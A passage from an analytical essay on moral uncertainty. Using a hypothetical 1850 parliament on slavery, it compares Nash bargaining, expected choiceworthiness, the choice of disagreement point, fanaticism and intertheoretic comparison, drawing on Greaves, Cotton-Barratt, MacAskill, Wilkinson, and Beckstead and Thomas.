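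The option of gradual emancipation can also hurt the abolitionists. If slavery is 5 per cent of the majority's concerns, the abolitionists are certain to get immediate abolition when gradual emancipation isn't available. When it is available, immediate abolition has only about a 16 per cent chance, with gradual emancipation otherwise. This is because gradual emancipation gives the abolitionists half of what they want on slavery at little loss to the majority, while moving from there to immediate abolition gives them the other half at nine times that loss.

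### Deciding issues separately or together

The abolitionists' prospects therefore depend heavily on which issues the person considers at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with the example of Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

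| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill one, fund extinction work | +10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | +9 | +9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | +10 |

If Jenny applies the Nash rule to each decision separately, she tosses a fair coin both times. Each of the four rows then has a probability of one in four, and the average score is 0 on both theories. If she takes the two decisions together, she lets the two die and funds the extinction work, which scores 9 on both theories.

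Nash bargaining would select this bargain outright even if her credences shifted so far that one theory had only 5 per cent. Each theory's scores run from −10 to +10, so a theory that gets +9 gives up one unit out of 20, or 0.05 of the range. When two views give most weight to different issues, a small minority view can get nearly its best outcome, but only if the issues are negotiated together.

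Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a defect. A usable rule has to work on smaller problems, because settling everything at once is impractical. They see no privileged way of dividing life into such problems, and conclude that a good rule should give much the same answer under many different divisions, which the Nash rule doesn't do. MEC avoids the difficulty if every theory agrees that the issues are separable, meaning that how good a choice is on one issue doesn't depend on what is chosen on the others.

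One could reply that the broadest framing is correct and the smaller ones are approximations, just as a utilitarian may be right about what makes an act good without being able to calculate all its consequences. That defends the rule as a standard, but it doesn't help the person in 1850 decide whether tariffs belong in the same bargain as slavery, and the abolitionists' chances depend on that decision.

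In *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, Hänni and Popper (2023) use the problem to argue that Nash bargaining is irrational. They rely on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each moral theory obeys the standard axioms for choosing between gambles, the person deciding obeys them too, and she never goes against a preference all her theories share. Then she must be maximising a weighted sum of the theories' scores, with the same weights in every decision.

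Their counterexample has two equally probable theories. In the first decision, the options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the two theories; in the second, (2, 0) and (0, 1). With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the Nash rule selects a fair coin toss each time. The first toss maximises a weighted sum only if the theories have equal weights, and the second only if the second theory has twice the weight of the first, so no positive weights fit both choices.

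The inconsistency can leave both theories worse off. The two coin tosses give them average totals of 1.5 and 1. If the person instead let the second theory win the first decision and gave the first theory a 90 per cent chance of winning the second, the totals would be 1.8 and 1.1. Hänni and Popper conclude that the Nash rule is rational for a single choice but not for several. Taking the decisions together would remove the loss in this example, but it would not satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. The Nash rule can rank a lottery strictly above each of the options in it, which violates one of the standard axioms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge the violation but don't count it as an objection in itself, since any rule that really differs from MEC must break one of those axioms.

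*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* reports a related pattern in experiments with software agents. It tests Nash voting, which is a voting game and does not use the Nash bargaining formula. When the agent faced a single trolley problem, where it could kill one person to save others, the number of lives at stake did not affect the result. When it faced two trolley problems in one episode, the number did matter. In another test, Nash voting failed to choose an available compromise, partly because each side knew its opponent well enough to counter the opponent's votes perfectly, given sufficient credence. Training against an unknown opponent produced compromises.

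### The choice of disagreement point

So far the fallback has been each view's worst outcome. Other fallbacks give very different results in 1850 with the same three options and credences.

| What happens if the views don't agree | Disagreement scores (majority, abolitionists) | Chance of gradual emancipation | Abolitionists' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each view gets its worst option | 0, 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
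| A lottery weighted by credence | 0.95, 0.05 | 12% | 0.06 |
| Slavery continues | 1, 0 | 0% | 0 |
| A breakdown that the majority finds much worse than abolition | −1, 0 | 100% | 0.5 |
| A breakdown that the abolitionists find much worse than slavery | 0, −1 | 0% | 0 |

Greaves uses the lottery in her version of the model. The lottery counts the abolitionists' small credence against them twice, though it seems fair because it gives each view a chance of winning equal to its credence. Their fallback is a 5 per cent chance of success, and they receive only a small share of the gains from bargaining because their exponent is also 0.05. They end up with 0.06, hardly more than they would have had without a deal. If the two views bargained from the same lottery with equal exponents, gradual emancipation would have a 30 per cent chance, the same as in the deal where 30 delegates vote for it under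 proportional chances voting.

Doing nothing is a natural fallback in many decisions, but reformers gain nothing by bargaining from it when the status quo is already the other side's best outcome. In 1850, doing nothing means that slavery continues. The majority wants exactly that, so no agreement can improve on it for them, and the abolitionists get nothing.

In the last two rows, disagreement is worse for one side than any of the three options, so that side has to accept poor terms to avoid it. If that side is the majority, the abolitionists get gradual emancipation outright. If it is the abolitionists, they give up even their 5 per cent minimum. The guarantee derived earlier holds only when disagreement is as bad for each view as its worst option.

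Even "worst outcome" is ambiguous. It could mean the worst of all the options, or the worst on the Pareto frontier, which is the set of options for which no alternative is better for one view without being worse for another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show why this matters with the example of Abdullah, a grant-maker choosing between cash transfers to the poor, leaflets promoting veganism and a programme to eradicate a disease. He then receives a fourth application, for migraine research that involves injecting rats with random chemicals. Every other proposal is at least as good on both of his theories and better on at least one, so the fourth application ought to make no difference.

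If each theory's fallback is its worst option, adding a bad option can change which one the Nash rule chooses. Suppose Abdullah divides his credence equally between a utilitarianism that counts every species and one that counts only humans. The two theories score cash at 10 and 10, leaflets at 20 and 0, and eradication at 15 and 9, and the rule chooses eradication. Adding the application for rat experiments, scored at −50 and 0, lowers the all-species theory's fallback from 10 to −50. This weakens that theory's bargaining position, and the rule chooses cash instead. Using only options on the frontier to set the fallback prevents this, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count as a reason to prefer that version.

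But the frontier version has a problem with the trade over tariffs. If the abolitionists care even slightly about tariffs, the frontier includes an outcome in which the majority loses on both slavery and tariffs. If they don't care about tariffs at all, that outcome is not on the frontier, because the majority's loss on tariffs benefits nobody. The majority's worst outcome is then losing on slavery alone, and the abolitionists are back to a 5 per cent chance. A faint preference about tariffs would therefore give them more influence than indifference would, which is hard to defend.

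A theory that is indifferent between all outcomes causes a worse problem. Greaves points out that the rule gives almost no guidance if the agent has any credence in such a theory. The theory's gain is always zero, so every option's product is zero. A single delegate who believes that nothing matters could therefore stop the whole procedure. One could exclude such delegates, but only by adding an exception to the formula.

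A more basic question is what it means for one person's moral beliefs to fail to agree. *Metanormative Methods*, a survey from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, considers a form of bargaining in which each view controls a share of a budget. It finds this a fairly literal description of a charity or a moral community, whose members can act separately, but an odd one of an individual, whose low-credence beliefs don't independently control her actions. It finds the description odder still if those beliefs have conflicting aims. The same doubt applies to a Nash bargain in 1850, because it's unclear what it would mean for a 5 per cent belief to walk out of a negotiation, as an abolitionist society could.

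### When a one per cent view wins outright

If the fallback is each view's worst outcome, the cap on the majority's loss also limits fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. She has read that about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, 11 or 12 orders of magnitude more than humans or chickens. Her credence in insect sentience is tiny but far above 10^−11, so she devotes almost all her time, money and energy to reducing insect suffering. Under the Nash rule with this fallback, her other views could lose at most a millionth of their range to a view with one-in-a-million credence, however many insects there were.

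Other disagreement points remove this protection. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take two options, where a₁ is the favourite of a high-credence view with credence p₁ and a₂ is the favourite of a low-credence view with credence p₂. With d as the disagreement point, the low-credence view wins outright if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two views' scores. The first fraction is what the majority loses by giving way, divided by how much further its score would fall if there were no agreement. The second is what the minority gains by winning the issue compared with no agreement, divided by what it gains compared with losing the issue. If no agreement and losing are equally bad for the minority, the second fraction is 1.

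For a view with 1 per cent credence, p₂/p₁ is 1/99, or about 0.0101. In this example, the majority loses 1 unit by giving way and would lose a further 200 in a breakdown, while the minority finds a breakdown no worse than losing. The right-hand side is 1/200 × 1 = 0.005. Since 0.0101 is larger, the 1 per cent view gets its favourite option for certain.

The two-option lottery explains this result. The line between a₁ and a₂ can be extended to an outcome as bad for the majority as a breakdown. The rule selects the available option nearest to the point that a lottery weighted by credence would give on this longer line. A 1 per cent chance of losing 201 units is an average loss of 2.01 units for the majority, which is more than the 1 unit it loses by giving way completely. Giving way completely is therefore the nearest available option. The majority would do so whenever the further fall from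 there to a breakdown was more than 99 times the loss from giving way.

The 5 abolitionists face a lower threshold, measured in the same way. If the only options are keeping slavery and abolishing it immediately, they win outright once a breakdown is more than 19 times worse for the majority than giving way. If gradual emancipation is available, they need a ratio of about 34, because the majority can avoid a breakdown by conceding less.

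A crank view with the same credence would win under the same conditions. So would a view whose supporters could make disagreement terrible for everyone else while caring little about the damage. Rethink Priorities asks whether a bargaining procedure should let worldviews extort one another and, if not, how to prohibit it formally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether real cases that look fanatical would meet their condition, because that depends on the disagreement point, and they find no uniquely compelling way to choose one.

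### From "inferior" to an open question

In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, though they called the matter "not completely clear-cut". That version uses structural normalisation, which puts the theories on a common scale by equalising some measure of the spread of their scores. Their two main reasons were the Nash rule's treatment of gambles and its dependence on how broadly one frames a decision. They thought the best case for resisting their conclusion was that bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism.

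Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still preferred MEC in the abstract of their 2023 working paper, but were more neutral in the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024. They wrote in its abstract that the bargaining model and MEC with structural normalisation both perform in many of the hoped-for ways, and that it seems an open question which is superior.

In the 1850 case, if MEC puts both views on a scale from 0 to 1, keeping slavery scores 0.95 and gradual emancipation scores 0.88, so MEC is certain to keep slavery. The Nash rule gives gradual emancipation a 50 per cent chance if the fallback is each view's worst outcome, but it keeps slavery if the fallback is the status quo.

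## The case for counting stakes, and how it leads to fanaticism

MEC favoured keeping slavery, by 0.95 to 0.88, because the calculation scored both views on a scale from 0 to 1, as if they had equally much at stake. A defender of MEC can say that using the same scale was the mistake. On the abolitionist view, slavery is one of the worst things people have ever done to each other, whereas on many of the majority's views abolition would only be a damaging mistake. If the abolitionists' stake is much larger, a rule that counts stakes may favour them even at a credence of 0.05.

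### A small chance of a grave wrong

The case of a person who gives up meat because of a view she thinks unlikely shows the appeal of MEC. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, she has 60 per cent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent credence that it is morally on a par with cannibalism. If the extra pleasure counts for 1 unit and the wrong for 1,000, eating meat has an expected gain of 0.6 and an expected loss of 400, so under MEC she would refrain. She would do the same even if the wrong were only twice as large as the pleasure, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6.

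MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would save Anne but leave her at half her healthy level of welfare, or it would cure Charlotte completely. If Susan splits it, both survive at slightly less than half their healthy level. Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

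| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option would recommend it. But MacAskill and colleagues think Susan clearly should split it, as MEC recommends, because either of the other options risks a grave wrong.

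They also argue more generally that people should treat moral doubts like factual ones. The standard advice for someone unsure of the facts is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. This advice can apply to morality even if a true moral theory could not have been false, because it also applies to mathematics. The thousandth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is 7.

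MacAskill and colleagues add the case of Sophie, who is certain that it would be wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which capacities make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different treatment, she might have to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she had before she could order dinner, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre.

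The case gives a strong reason to treat moral and factual doubt alike, but it doesn't establish how to treat them. MacAskill and colleagues accept this. If we should give extra weight to bad outcomes when handling factual risk, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows, they would handle moral risk that way too. The analogy also means that any fault in the standard advice about factual doubt carries over to MEC.

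Another objection is that MEC demands too much of people. A rich person with a modest credence in Peter Singer's view that the rich must give away much of their income might have to do this. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this objection double-counts the sacrifice, since its size is already a reason to have less credence in Singer's view. Likewise, the person in 1850 can't reject MEC on the grounds that abolition would ruin the planters, because her 0.95 credence and the majority's scores already take that into account.

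### Stakes in the 1850 parliament

Let S be the number of majority units that equal one abolitionist unit. Since both columns of scores run from 0 to 1, S is also the ratio between what the two views have at stake. The expected choiceworthiness of each option is then:

- Keep slavery: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
- Gradual emancipation: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 × S = 0.855 + 0.025S
- Immediate abolition: 0.05 × S = 0.05S

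Gradual emancipation overtakes slavery when S is above 3.8, because 0.025S then exceeds 0.095. Immediate abolition overtakes gradual emancipation when S is above 34.2, because 0.025S then exceeds 0.855.

| S | Keep slavery | Gradual emancipation | Immediate abolition | MEC chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.05 | Keep slavery |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.105 | 0.5 | Gradual emancipation |
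| 40 | 0.95 | 1.855 | 2 | Immediate abolition |

This is far more than the abolitionists could get from a vote or from the Nash rule. With the fallback at each view's worst outcome, the Nash rule gave them an even chance of gradual emancipation, and multiplying their scores by a thousand didn't improve it. Under MEC, with S at 40, they are certain to get everything they want against 95 delegates. They don't need tariffs to trade or a split opposition. For someone who thinks a moral procedure ought to have ended slavery in 1850, this is the best argument for MEC.

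An S of 40 doesn't seem too high either. A person who gave abolitionism a 5 per cent chance of being true could easily think that, if it was true, slavery was more than 40 times as bad as the loss of the slaveholders' property.

### How a fringe view wins by the same sum

If a minority view has credence p and the pattern of scores is the same, MEC selects the compromise once S is above 0.2 × (1 − p)/p, and the minority's favourite option once S is above 1.8 × (1 − p)/p.

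| Credence in the minority view | S needed for the compromise | S needed for its favourite option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 in 100 | 3.8 | 34.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 19.8 | 178.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 200 | about 1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 200,000 | about 1.8 million |

Suppose the person in 1850 also hears that ploughing is mass murder, because it kills worms and a worm's death is as bad as a human's. She gives this a credence of one in a million. She can plough as usual, leave some fields unploughed, which sacrifices a tenth of what the ordinary view has at stake, or give up farming. Under MEC, she should leave some fields unploughed once S reaches about 200,000. If she thinks S would be 2 million on the worm view, she should stop farming. A version of the view with more at stake is enough to change the result, without any new evidence about worms.

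This is fanaticism, and MEC has no upper limit that would prevent it. She could try to avoid it by giving less credence to views with more at stake. That works if her credence falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, so that a view with ten times as much at stake gets at most a tenth of the credence. But there is often no good reason for credence to fall so fast. If she learned that there were ten times as many worms as she had thought, the worm view would have ten times as much at stake, and she would have no less reason to believe it.

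Heiyau is in this position. She devotes her life to insects although she is almost sure that they feel nothing. The 10^19 insects outnumber people by more than a billion to one, or about nine orders of magnitude, rather than the 11 or 12 that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give. If her credence in insect sentience is one in a million, the expected number of sentient insects is 10^13, over a thousand times the human population. Insects would take priority even if each sentient one counted for only a thousandth as much as a person.

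Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call her behaviour arguably inappropriate, but they say it isn't completely clear that fanaticism is objectionable, or that a reasonable rule can avoid it. They give the related example of a person who is almost certain that holidays are fine, but resolves never to take another because she has a very slight credence that taking one is as bad as walking past a drowning child.

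The computer science paper *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) applies the same arithmetic to a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, a person has collapsed and will die without help. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. A utilitarian theory with a credence of 0.99 scores choosing the left room at −1 and the right room at −2. A deontological theory with a credence of 0.01, on which the robot has a very strong duty to anyone in immediate danger, scores choosing the left room at −10,000 and the right room at −1,000.

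MEC gives the left room −100.99 and the right room −11.98, so the robot goes right, and it would keep doing so until credence in the deontological theory fell below about one in 9,000. Credence here means how widely a society supports a theory, and Szabo and colleagues object that the robot ignores what nearly all the people it serves believe. The choice itself isn't absurd, since many people would go to the person they could see, but the method looks wrong because the theory with 99 per cent support has almost no effect on the totals. The example also assumes that both theories' scores are on one scale. If the deontological theory's −10,000 and −1,000 were −10 and −1, the totals would be −1.09 and −1.99, and the robot would go left.

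### When a view has infinite stakes

Some moral views treat the stakes as infinite. On an absolutist view, certain acts are wrong however much good they would do. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug could save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which scores the lie at +9.99, and 1 per cent in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of the lie is minus infinity, so MEC forbids it.

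MacAskill and colleagues quote two replies to this problem from a 2006 paper by the philosopher Jacob Ross. One is to accept the result, however counterintuitive it seems at first. The other is that, if Doug has made a mistake, it lies in his credences. He should have given such an extreme theory no credence, or at most an infinitesimal one, smaller than every ordinary positive number.

MacAskill and colleagues reject giving absolutism either zero or infinitesimal credence. Zero credence means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind, but it's easy to imagine evidence for absolutism, such as a consensus among thoughtful people who had studied it for years. They also think an infinitesimal credence would be overconfident, because Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, held absolutist views.

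Accepting the result is no better, because MEC then stops working. Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and once he allows for views on which either option is infinitely right, the totals are undefined. The person in 1850 would have the same difficulty. Some abolitionists might hold that no benefit could justify owning a human being, and some defenders of slavery might say the same about seizing property. If she gives both views any credence, MEC can't determine which option she should choose, even if she gives one more credence than the other.

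MacAskill and colleagues mainly answer that infinite stakes cause the same problem for factual uncertainty. For example, nobody can completely rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. They expect that whatever solves the factual problem will probably solve the moral one too, although they concede that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution. This is a fair defence against the charge that MEC creates the problem, but it leaves open what to do until someone finds a solution.

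MacAskill and colleagues also suggest that Doug's problem depends on how he compares the two theories. The calculation assumed that both theories place the same value on saving a life, which makes the absolutist's objection to lying infinitely large. Doug could instead assume that both theories consider a lie equally bad. Saving a life would then have ordinary value on the utilitarian view but only infinitesimal value on the absolutist view. MacAskill and colleagues find this second comparison less intuitive, but they think Doug should give it some credence. If that credence is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism, MEC recommends the lie.

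That gets the intuitive answer in an odd way, by letting one extreme claim outweigh another. A ninety-ninth of 1 per cent is about one in ten thousand, so an unlikely hypothesis about how to compare the theories now decides the matter. It does so only because the stakes on that hypothesis are infinitely larger than on the ordinary utilitarian calculation.

### Where S comes from

All these results require a value for S, which is an intertheoretic comparison and so can't be read off the scores within each column.

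In some cases the comparison is easy. Susan's two views agree about Anne's welfare and differ only over whether Charlotte's counts, so their stakes can be measured in the same unit. The person in 1850 could find S in the same way if one of her views counted only the owners' welfare and the other counted everyone's equally. Suppose immediate abolition would reduce the owners' welfare by 1 unit and increase that of the enslaved by 41. The first view then has 1 unit at stake and the second has a net 40, so S is 40.

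But many defences of slavery weren't about welfare. A person who thought that scripture permitted slavery, or that property rights forbade interference, had no unit in common with an abolitionist who appealed to human dignity. For views like these, critics of MEC say that S is undefined. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several philosophers who raise this objection, including Edward Gracely, John Broome and Brian Hedden.

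An earlier critic, James Hudson, gave pleasure and self-realisation as examples of values that obviously couldn't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of Rebecca, who thinks it equally likely that a good life is one of pleasure or one of self-realisation. She can choose a life of maximum pleasure with almost no self-realisation, a life of study and seclusion with almost no pleasure, or a middle path. On the middle path, she gives up one cocktail on the beach compared with the first life and one morning of contemplation compared with the second. It seems clear that she should take it, and they infer that people can compare even these values when the case is extreme enough.

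The Rebecca example supports only a very rough comparison between the views. If the middle path scores 0.999 on both views and each of the other lives scores 1 on one view and 0 on the other, MEC selects the middle path for any S between about 0.001 and 999. The Nash rule would also select it, without comparing the views at all. In the 1850 example, MEC selects keeping slavery if S is 3, gradual emancipation if S is 10 and immediate abolition if S is 40. Someone could agree with MacAskill and colleagues about Rebecca and still doubt that anyone could estimate S well enough to choose among these three policies.

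Gustafsson suggests a rule for people who think that only some theories are comparable. They sort their theories into classes whose members share a scale, find the class with the highest total credence, and apply MEC within it. Suppose 30 of the 95 majority delegates defend slavery on welfare grounds and share a scale with the 5 abolitionists, while the other 65 belong to smaller classes. The class of 35 then decides alone. Its 30 defenders of slavery outnumber the abolitionists by only 6 to 1, so gradual emancipation wins once S is above 1.2 and immediate abolition once it is above 10.8. If the abolitionists share a scale with nobody, they have no influence. MacAskill and colleagues object that when no theories are comparable, this rule becomes My Favourite Theory again, and a person may have to follow a theory with a tiny credence even when its verdict conflicts with all the others.

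The moral parliament and the Nash rule avoid the problem because they depend only on how much each issue matters within a view, compared with the other issues. These relative stakes don't give a value for S.

When theories aren't comparable, MacAskill and colleagues would rescale the theories' scores by a fixed procedure before applying MEC. That limits what an extreme view can gain, but it also limits what the abolitionists can gain.

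### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Few philosophers have defended fanaticism, and most who have did so because maximising expected value required it. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for it without assuming that we should maximise expected value. Wilkinson considers factual uncertainty, so the small probabilities in his cases are probabilities of outcomes, not credences in moral views.

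He imagines someone with $2,000 to give to charity. One charity would spend it on bed nets and certainly prevent one death. The other researches computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that could be common in the very distant future. The donation has a tiny chance of making the research succeed and so supporting infinitely many happy lives. Maximising expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, and even if the bed nets would save a billion people.

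Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any guaranteed amount of value, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, a gamble with that probability of yielding a large enough, but still finite, amount of value is better than the guarantee.

He admits that this conflicts with his own intuition, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason to doubt the intuition that a tiny chance can never matter, but they don't show that a tiny chance of a huge gain outweighs a billion lives.

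The positive case for fanaticism is that rejecting it has worse consequences than accepting it. One is that the ranking of options then depends on events that nobody can affect. The usual way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how much value counts, so that each further good life adds less than the one before. Suppose the value of a history with N billion good lives is N/(N + 10), which never reaches 1, and the choice is between adding 1 billion good lives for certain and taking a 5 per cent chance of adding 100 billion.

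| Good lives already lived | Gain from the certain option | Expected gain from the gamble | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.091 | 0.045 | Certain option |
| 90 billion | 0.001 | 0.0025 | Gamble |

Wilkinson, adapting an objection from the philosopher Derek Parfit, argues that one would have to find out how many people lived good lives in the past, including in ancient Egypt, to know which option is better. He adds that opponents of fanaticism will often refuse to rank a gamble above a guarantee even when they know that learning more about such remote events would lead them to do so, whatever they learned. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure in opposite ways or let tiny differences in probability change their rankings drastically. A forum post condensing the paper, *Summary*, notes that the objections about remote events rely on totalism,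 the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total value, so they have less force against someone who rejects it.

### Fifty thousand small trades

Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism must turn down attractive trades. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that a long series of such trades leads to a terrible result. A dying woman, for example, has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², which is only about 0.1 per cent lower, and she accepts again. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

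| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Probability that it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 |
| 2,302 | 10^2,302 | about 0.1 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^−21 |

After 50,000 trades she is practically certain to die that night. Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first.

She has three options. She could be *reckless* and accept that the last ticket is better than the first. A reckless person would give up any sure thing, however good, for any chance, however small, of a large enough prize. She could be *timid* and refuse one of the trades because, at that point, a slight fall in the probability matters more to her than any increase in the prize, however large. Or she could accept that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the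 first. Her rankings would then be *non-transitive*, meaning that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. These are the only options because, if she isn't timid, each trade can be made attractive, and if her rankings are also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas think that all three are deeply unpalatable. Recklessness conflicts with a principle that sounds undeniable, that a gamble can't be better than every one of its possible results. The St Petersburg gamble has a 1/2 chance of yielding 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of yielding 4, a 1/8 chance of yielding 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble seems better than any of its finite prizes. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory allows gambles like this, unless it gives up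 the even more compelling principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens.

Reckless people are also likely to become obsessed with infinity. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that believes, correctly and with near certainty, that infinite value is impossible. It can build a utopia or spend its resources looking for infinite value. If its members were reckless, they would probably keep searching for as long as they had any doubt, and never build the utopia.

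Timidity has problems too. The natural explanation for refusing a trade is that value has a limit, but a limit makes rankings depend on the distant past, as in Wilkinson's argument. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that there is a limit to how bad things can get, because further years of a bad life don't seem to matter less and less. The same doubt applies to slavery, since an abolitionist whose view had such a limit would have to say that, beyond some point, enslaving another million people made things hardly any worse.

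*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post written in response, rejects the demand to choose. It argues that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can put it aside without being irrational, as they have for most of history. This may be sensible advice for the dying woman, but it is harder to apply to the 1850 parliament. Somebody there would have to decide whether an S of 40 is ordinary and an S of 200,000 is huge, which the rule was supposed to settle.

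### From uncertain facts to uncertain morals

A similar chain runs from abolitionism to the worm view. The first view has 5 per cent credence and an S of 40, which is enough for immediate abolition under MEC. Each later view has 0.1 per cent less credence than the one before, in relative terms, and ten times as much at stake. If one view deserves to win, it's hard to see why the next shouldn't. After about 10,800 steps, the credence is down to one in a million. Anyone who wants the first view to win and the last to lose has to reject some step, and hold that the minute fall in credence there counts for more than any increase in the stakes.

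The moral version is weaker than the original in one respect, because each step needs a new intertheoretic comparison. The devil's tickets all offer years of happy life, so it is clear which prize is larger. A critic who thinks intertheoretic comparisons are meaningless can refuse the first step, but then she must also give up MEC's argument for freeing the slaves. The chain is therefore most troubling for people who accept that argument.

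The forum post *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that the fanatical view should prevail even when it has less credence than its rivals. It compares, for example, 50,000 units of value on a view that ignores small risks with a tiny chance of infinite value on a view that doesn't, and ranks the second higher. But this puts both views' units on one scale, which critics of intertheoretic comparison say can't be done.

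Beckstead and Thomas have a separate argument that doesn't need such comparisons. It uses Harsanyi's theorem, which Hänni and Popper used against the Nash rule. Suppose a person and all her theories rank gambles by expected score. Suppose also that she follows her theories wherever they agree, and prefers any gamble that is better on one of them and worse on none. Then her own score must be a weighted sum of theirs, with a positive weight on each. If one of the theories is reckless, meaning that its scores have no upper limit, she must be reckless too, because multiplying those scores by a positive weight, however tiny, still leaves them without a limit. For example, if the weight is one in a billion and a gamble has a one in a million chance of yielding its prize, the prize has to score more than 10^15 on the reckless theory for the gamble to beat a sure thing worth 1 unit on her own scale.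 Some prize scores that high because the theory's scores have no limit.

It is hard to avoid this result by adjusting credences, because it seems unreasonable to have zero credence in every reckless theory. The standard forms of utilitarianism, for example, are reckless about creating good lives. Beckstead and Thomas note two qualifications. First, the requirement that a person follow her moral theories where they agree is most plausible when her factual and moral doubts are independent. Second, the argument assumes that the prize is at least somewhat good according to all her theories. Otherwise, one theory's negative value for the prize may cancel out another's positive value. The 1850 parliament is such a case, because freeing more people is a gain on one view and a loss on the other.

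Beckstead and Thomas say the result could be read as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty. My Favourite Theory avoids the result because it can ignore a theory that prefers one option even when no other theory disagrees. Philosophers such as Brian Weatherson, who deny that there are interesting rules about how to act on moral doubts, also avoid it. The Nash rule avoids it because it doesn't rank gambles by an expected score.

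The theorem also gives fanatical views less influence than it may appear to, because it requires only that the weights be positive. In the 1850 parliament every score lies between 0 and 1, so a small weight on a view means a small influence. Gradual emancipation wins only if the abolitionists' weight is more than a fifth of the majority's, and immediate abolition only if it is more than 1.8 times the majority's. A person who gave the worm view a weight of one in a million would go on ploughing and still meet the theorem's conditions, as would a person who gave the abolitionists a weight of one in a thousand and kept slavery.

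## The case for limiting extreme claims

A person who maximises a weighted sum of scores still has to choose the weights. If she bases them on each view's own claims about the stakes, the worm view can eventually outweigh everything else. If she ignores stakes, the 5 abolitionists get only the influence that their small credence gives them. Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for rules that give a view more influence when it has more at stake, but only up to a point.

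### Putting every view on the same scale

The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested treating the best option in a decision as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This is the scale from 0 to 1 on which keeping slavery won under MEC by 0.95 to 0.88. Lockhart defended the scale as fair competition among theories. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that it was arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise the distance between the best option and the average one.

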